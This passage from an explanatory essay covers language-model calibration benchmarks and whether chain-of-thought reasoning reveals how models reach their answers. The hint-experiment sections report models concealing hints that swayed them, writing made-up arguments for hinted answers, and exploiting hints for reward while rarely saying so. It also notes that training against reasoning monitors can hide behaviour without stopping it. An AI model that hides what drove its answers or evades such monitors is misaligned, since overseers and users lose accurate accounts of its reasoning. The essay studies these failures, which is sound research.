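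This result is awkward for the view that models guess only because nobody penalises them. These models had been told the penalty, and a model that could judge its own chances would have used it to stay above zero. Perhaps training on the old kind of test left them with a habit of guessing, or perhaps they couldn't tell which answers were doubtful. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Developers can also choose their own training rewards, so public tests can't carry all the blame. (Three of the four authors work or worked for OpenAI.)

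The models did have some usable information about their errors. In another part of the experiment, each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention a penalty. The figures for wrong answers are differences between published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
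|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The checked version of GPT-5 gave 7 percentage points fewer right answers and 30 points fewer wrong ones. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a ranking by accuracy would put the checked version lower. Some developers have begun to report other scores. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, includes a net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

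### Recent tests of calibration

In mid-2025, most models had calibration errors (average gaps between confidence and accuracy) above 70 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. None answered more than 30% of the questions correctly.

Difficult exams can exaggerate overconfidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On an exam made up of those 100 questions, the model would be 90% confident and always wrong. Humanity's Last Exam was designed to be hard for the best models, so the choice of questions may explain some of the gap between their confidence and their accuracy.

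Questions about the future are a fairer test because nobody can select the ones that models got wrong. Nel's KalshiBench, from December 2025, tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after the models' training data ended. Nel reported calibration errors from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2, and concluded that extra reasoning had made calibration worse.

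That conclusion probably rests on a misunderstanding. The instructions asked for a yes-or-no answer, then for the probability that the answer was *yes*. A model that answers "no" and is 95% sure should therefore write 5. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but wrote a number below 50 only once, so it was almost certainly stating confidence in its own answer. Nel's scoring treated its confident "no" as a confident "yes". Claude Opus 4.5 answered "no" 191 times and wrote a number below 50 on 177 questions, so it seems to have followed the instruction much more often. This may be the main reason it looked so much better.

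We can avoid most of the problem by comparing each model's average confidence in its answers with how often they were right, as Moore and colleagues did with human forecasters.

| Model | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
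| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five were still overconfident, though with 300 questions, chance could shift each figure by about 5 points either way. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, its confidence averaged 96%, but it was wrong 28% of the time. On similar questions, a user who knows this record could read its "96%" as about 72%, just as someone who knows Carl's record can correct his rain forecasts.

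Models can do much better when they have good comparisons to work from. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, showed models how other AI agents had done on cybersecurity tasks, then had them estimate how often a given agent succeeded. The calibration errors of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were between 1.6 and 4.1 points. A success rate is easier to predict than a single event because it averages out much of the luck. The plausible ranges the models gave with their estimates contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. So even a model whose best guesses are good may misjudge how far off they could be.

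Comparing Brier scores across different question sets can mislead here too. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 on KalshiBench, while GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, scored a better 0.186 on a different set of questions about the news. Most of that gap comes from the question sets. Always forecasting the share of events that happened would have scored 0.24 on KalshiBench, where 40% happened, and 0.204 on the other set, where 28.5% did. GPT-OSS also received summaries of relevant news articles, while the KalshiBench models saw only the question and its description.

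### Training on a scoring rule

If rewards for right answers teach a model to be too sure, developers could reward it with a proper scoring rule instead. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), including Tetlock, compared five such rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about past news events, giving it only articles from before each forecast date. The model wrote eight forecasts for each question. The training made it more likely to reason as it had for forecasts that scored better than the average of the eight, and less likely to reason as it had for those that scored worse.

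The rules give different penalties for the same mistake. If an event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.81 for a forecast of 10% and only slightly higher, 0.98, for a forecast of 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. Of the two "beta" rules in the comparison, one puts more weight on errors at low probabilities and the other on errors near 50%.

The table shows results on 965 new questions. Discrimination is how often the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

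| Training rule | Brier score | Calibration error (points) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.1861 | 11.0 | 72.5% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.7 | 75.1% |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 4.3 | 74.1% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 5.4 | 73.5% |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.1677 | 4.5 | 73.7% |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.1731 | 9.5 | 73.7% |

Brier training gave the best Brier score and discrimination, and logarithmic training gave the lowest calibration error, but each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues ran both versions three times each, the logarithmic one had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the two were equal on discrimination. The logarithmic version still had a lower average calibration error (4.3 points against 6.6), although its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. Choosing between these two rules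 seems to matter much less than training on one of them.

Much of the improvement was of a kind that is easy to get without training. Turtel and colleagues estimate that more than half of it came from removing a systematic bias in the model's probabilities. Someone with a record of the untrained model's forecasts could have corrected a bias like that, but the comparison doesn't include a version corrected this way. Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score to 0.1788, achieving about a third of the gain from Brier training.

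Outcomes are also a noisy reward, because a bad forecast can outscore a good one by luck. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, instead rewards a model for matching the price on a busy prediction market. Like proxy scores based on a crowd's forecast, this method removes the luck of single outcomes but passes on the crowd's mistakes.

It isn't clear whether the gains would carry over to other subjects. Turtel and colleagues tested their models only on more news questions from the same source, and only 27% of the events in the training questions happened. A model could do well on these questions partly by learning to lower its probabilities, which would hurt it on questions where most answers are "yes". Learning to forecast elections also may not teach a model how likely it is to have misread a treaty. To find out, researchers would have to train a model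 on one kind of question and measure its calibration on several others.

### What users can tell from an answer

Most people who use a chatbot never ask it for a probability, so they have to judge how far to trust an answer from the way it is written, which is a poor guide. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged only somewhat more often when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones.

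These figures imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong. Among answers with a hedge, 64% were wrong, so a hedge was a useful warning. But 40% of the answers without a hedge were also wrong, which is close to the overall rate, so the absence of a hedge gave users little reason to trust an answer more.

The models were especially bad at detecting when a question left something out. If the minister asks when "the treaty" expires, and her country has signed several, a careful adviser would ask which one she means. When models answered questions like this, they were wrong 52% of the time. Only 27 of 471 such answers mentioned the missing information or stated the assumption behind the answer.

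In Sah and colleagues' experiments, listeners who couldn't check an adviser's accuracy followed confident advisers almost completely, which suggests that people will respond similarly to confident AI systems. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested people's trust in language models directly in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). People who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling which answers to trust.

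## Whether an AI system's stated reasoning reveals its process

Suppose the AI system supports its date for the border treaty by writing that the two states signed it in 1962 for a term of 25 years, so it expired in 1987. If the minister can look up the signing date and the term, it doesn't matter where the argument came from. If she can't, she may still take the explanation as process evidence, because it describes a sensible way of finding the answer. But if the system copied 1987 from an unreliable web page and then wrote an argument to fit, the argument is no evidence of how reliable its next answer will be.

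Some systems work through a problem in writing before answering, producing a *chain of thought*. Others explain an answer only afterwards. Many researchers treat these texts as showing how the system reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

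### How people explain their own choices

People also give reasons that don't match what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

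In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the rate of expected answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers with reasons such as "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions by picking a cause that seems plausible, without consulting any memory of how they decided. People who had only read about an experiment named much the same causes as people who had taken part. Explanations produced this way can be correct, but an outsider could have guessed them.

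The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Since 10% of students gave the expected word without prompting, about half of those who gave it after learning the pairs would probably have done so anyway. For these students, reasons such as "My mother uses Tide" may have been true.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. It argues that the stocking experiment tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, which is different from observing the decision itself. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs and liked the last one best without knowing that its position made her like it. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but someone relying on the shopper's judgement still needs to know about the hidden influence, because it may lead her to a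 bad choice next time.

### Planting a hint

AI researchers test stated reasoning in a similar way, by adding an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. Reasoning is *faithful* if it accurately reports what produced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available models on 498 multiple-choice questions, as follows:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
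3. If the model switches to that option, Young counts it as influenced by the hint.
4. Another AI model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

Young took the method from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

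Young's rates were higher, from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a more lenient judge may explain the difference.

The choice of judge matters greatly. Young also classified the same cases by searching for key phrases, and sent only the unmatched cases to a panel of three AI judges.

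| Hint | Acknowledged, single AI judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key contains it | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, while the single judge looked for signs that the answer depended on it. Much of the gap in that row probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor and then gives other grounds for the answer.

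An ordinary user may see even less than the judges did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer shown to the user didn't. Only about a third of the final answers mentioned it.

Anthropic had reported that its newer models hardly used such hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a forum post describing partly automated research on 30 models, found that models still used them, though less often when the hint was wrong. All 30 were less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was right than when it was wrong. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still about 20 points after either of two checks for flaws in the comparison.

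Those cases are especially hard for a user to notice, because a correct hint leads to a correct answer, and the model can often write a valid argument for it. The minister could check that argument and find no fault, yet not learn that the model would have failed without the hint. For the newest models, the post's findings rest only on summaries of the reasoning, because their developers don't release the full text.

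*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. Every explanation leaves something out. But this omission is serious because the model chose a different option when asked the same question without the hint, so the reasons it gave for the new answer hadn't been enough to produce it before.

Faithful reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In Young's figures, the models that acknowledged hints more often tended to do better on the questions without hints (a correlation of about 0.7 across the 12 models). But *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which measures whether answers depend on steps that shouldn't support them, found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, though models tended to be more uncertain about their less faithful answers. Faithfulness may therefore be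 more useful for choosing a model than for deciding which of its answers to believe.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments reveal only that something is missing from an explanation, not what the model did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out. They built an approximate copy of the model from parts called features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea, such as a number ending in 9. They traced how these features affected one another, then tested their conclusions by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

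The model added 36 and 59 using two routes at once. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other used the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens, which is how schools teach addition but differs from the process the researchers had traced.

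Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its method of adding developed as training improved its predictions. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three other models also depart from the school method, representing numbers as points on a spiral.

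A user who believed the false explanation might trust the model to add ten-digit numbers, because the school method works for numbers of any length. The model's actual method, combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit, may not work nearly as well on numbers that long.

This is a single example, which the researchers chose because the tracing worked. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

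### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

The sum was easy enough for the model to do without writing anything, and it gave its explanation afterwards. A person who multiplies two four-digit numbers on paper usually leaves a much better record, because they use the written steps to get the answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that chains of thought can be useful in this way even if they leave things out, and suggests thinking of them as a scratchpad.

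Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this idea on Google's Gemini models in 2025. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the test on 11 models from several companies. In the test, a simple hint stated a wrong answer, while a complex hint gave a calculation that the model had to carry out to find the hinted option. If the model had to do that calculation in writing, a reader could see that it was using the hint.

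All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance, and often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 followed simple hints without mentioning them 38 percentage points more often than chance, but complex hints only 5 points more often. Most of the other models were also close to chance on complex hints. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but its reasoning nearly always mentioned them.

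The experiment can't show whether the models were unable to use complex hints without writing out their reasoning or just less inclined to follow them. A task that one model has to work through in writing may be easy for another. Most of the models needed written reasoning to decode hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but written reasoning raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. As models improve, they may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

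Models often mentioned a hint even when they could have worked it out without writing out the steps. This is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that further training could remove this habit, since the task doesn't require it.

Even on a harder problem, the written steps may not be the whole process. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research that found models follow the written steps and take internal shortcuts at the same time. Still, the minister has more reason to trust the system's stated reasoning for a long calculation of winter grain supplies than its explanation of a treaty date, because it could have recalled the date from memory.

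### Rewarding steps or answers

Developers influence a model's reasoning in training by rewarding either its final answer (*outcome supervision*) or each step of its reasoning (*process supervision*). This resembles the choice between holding people accountable for results and for process, except that training changes the process itself.

Suppose a model writes that a treaty was signed in 1957 for 30 years and therefore expired in 1987. The signing year and the term are both wrong, but the errors cancel out, so the expiry date is right. Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including the errors. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that process supervision can correct such mistakes even when the final answer is right.

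*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes one way to assign the credit. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution gets a reward $r_i$. Under outcome supervision, every word in solution $i$ receives the same credit:

$$\text{credit} = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards in the group}}$$

Under process supervision, the rewards for individual steps are put on a common scale in the same way, and each word receives the total for its own step and all later ones. If a wrong step is worth −1 and a right step or answer is worth +1, the treaty solution gets these credits:

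| Step | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| "Signed in 1957" (wrong) | +1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| "For 30 years" (wrong) | +1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| "1957 + 30 = 1987" (right) | +1 | +1 |

Outcome supervision makes both false statements more likely in future. Process supervision discourages the first and leaves the second alone.

The early experiments used mathematics, where people can tell with some confidence whether a step is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that models trained to judge solutions by their final answers gave roughly the same feedback as people judging the steps. The paper predicts less agreement in other subjects, because wrong steps in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers.

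*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two approaches by training models to pick the best of 500 solutions to each problem. Models trained on judgements of steps picked better solutions than models trained on outcomes, however much training data they had. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that the step-trained approach solved 78% of the test problems from MATH, the set of competition problems on which forecasters later underestimated AI.

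Newer training still relies on outcomes where they are easy to check. In 2026, Turtel and colleagues trained a forecasting model and rewarded only its final probabilities. The last stage of training for OLMo-3, an openly documented model, rewarded answers that a program can verify.

Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3 after each stage of training. The model followed simple hints most often after it was trained to imitate example answers, but it was also most likely to acknowledge them at that stage. The next stage trained it on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. It then followed hints less often but was less likely to acknowledge them, and it sometimes constructed an argument for the hinted answer and presented it as its own reasoning. The final stage reduced hint-following again but didn't make the model more likely to acknowledge hints. The answers marked as better may have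 looked more independent, but the experiment didn't test this explanation, and other models may develop differently.

Rewarding steps may teach a model to write steps that merely look right to the grader. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 steps are wrong, and the grader rejects 60 of those. Of the 940 steps the grader approves, 40 are wrong, or about 4%. Training then replaces the 60 rejected steps with 30 correct ones and 30 that are wrong but more convincing. The model now makes only 70 errors, but the grader approves all 1,000 steps. Because 7% of the approved steps are wrong, the grader's approval is weaker evidence that a step is right than it was before training.

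The Good Judgment Project's process group got higher ratings for its explanations, although its forecasts were worse. Dhoot and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues on a similar problem in AI. Training a model against a monitor that reads its chain of thought can make the reasoning harder to read without stopping the behaviour it was meant to stop. Developers who want to use stated reasoning as evidence therefore have a reason to keep at least one monitor's verdicts out of training.

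### Checks that don't rely on the explanation

The minister can test a system's answers against one another without relying on its stated reasoning. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that the border closes and a 50% chance that grain prices rise if it closes. The chance of both should be 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If it gives 35% for both, at least one of its three numbers must be wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compared AI forecasters' Brier scores with how badly they failed such tests. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, and tests involving conditional probabilities, like the one above, were among the best predictors of accuracy. But the paper compared whole forecasting systems, so its results don't show that a consistent set of answers about one border is likely to be right.

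Correcting inconsistencies may also improve forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) trained a model to revise another system's forecasts, and the average Brier score fell by about 9%, from 0.152 to between 0.137 and 0.139 in three training runs. On the opposite questions, such as whether the border will stay *open*, the score fell by 20%. A forecaster whose probabilities for the two versions add up to 100% gets the same score on both, so the larger improvement suggests that the original system's forecasts often depended on the question's wording.

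Simple questions can expose the same fault. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models answered "Yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X, so at least one answer had to be wrong.

The minister can also change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. Young's hints are a partial test of this kind, but how often they swayed a model is a poor guide to its accuracy. The four models swayed most often averaged 81% correct on the original questions, compared with 75% for the four swayed least often. With so few models, luck could explain this difference. It may also be reasonable to follow some of the hints, since a professor's opinion is normally evidence about the answer.

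Changing the order of the options is a cleaner test, because it gives the model no new information. When Young picked a wrong option and moved it to the top of the list, models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 cases, or about 3%. A switch is a good reason to doubt that answer, but a model can give the same wrong answer in every order.

The remaining possibility is to inspect the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced an internal step from Dallas to Texas before the answer, Austin. When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment is much stronger evidence about the process than a written explanation, because changing the step changed the answer accordingly.

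A confirmed step can still contain a false belief. If the model had wrongly placed Dallas in California, the same method could have traced how it reached the wrong capital. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also describes this kind of tracing as laborious and limited to individual examples, so the method can't yet provide an error rate for thousands of answers.

Reading a model's internal signals for truth may be more practical. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites research by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that a simple formula can distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. But the formula can detect only what the model represents as true, which may be wrong. Before relying on the formula for treaty dates, the minister's office would have to test it on dates the office had already checked and count how many of the errors it caught.
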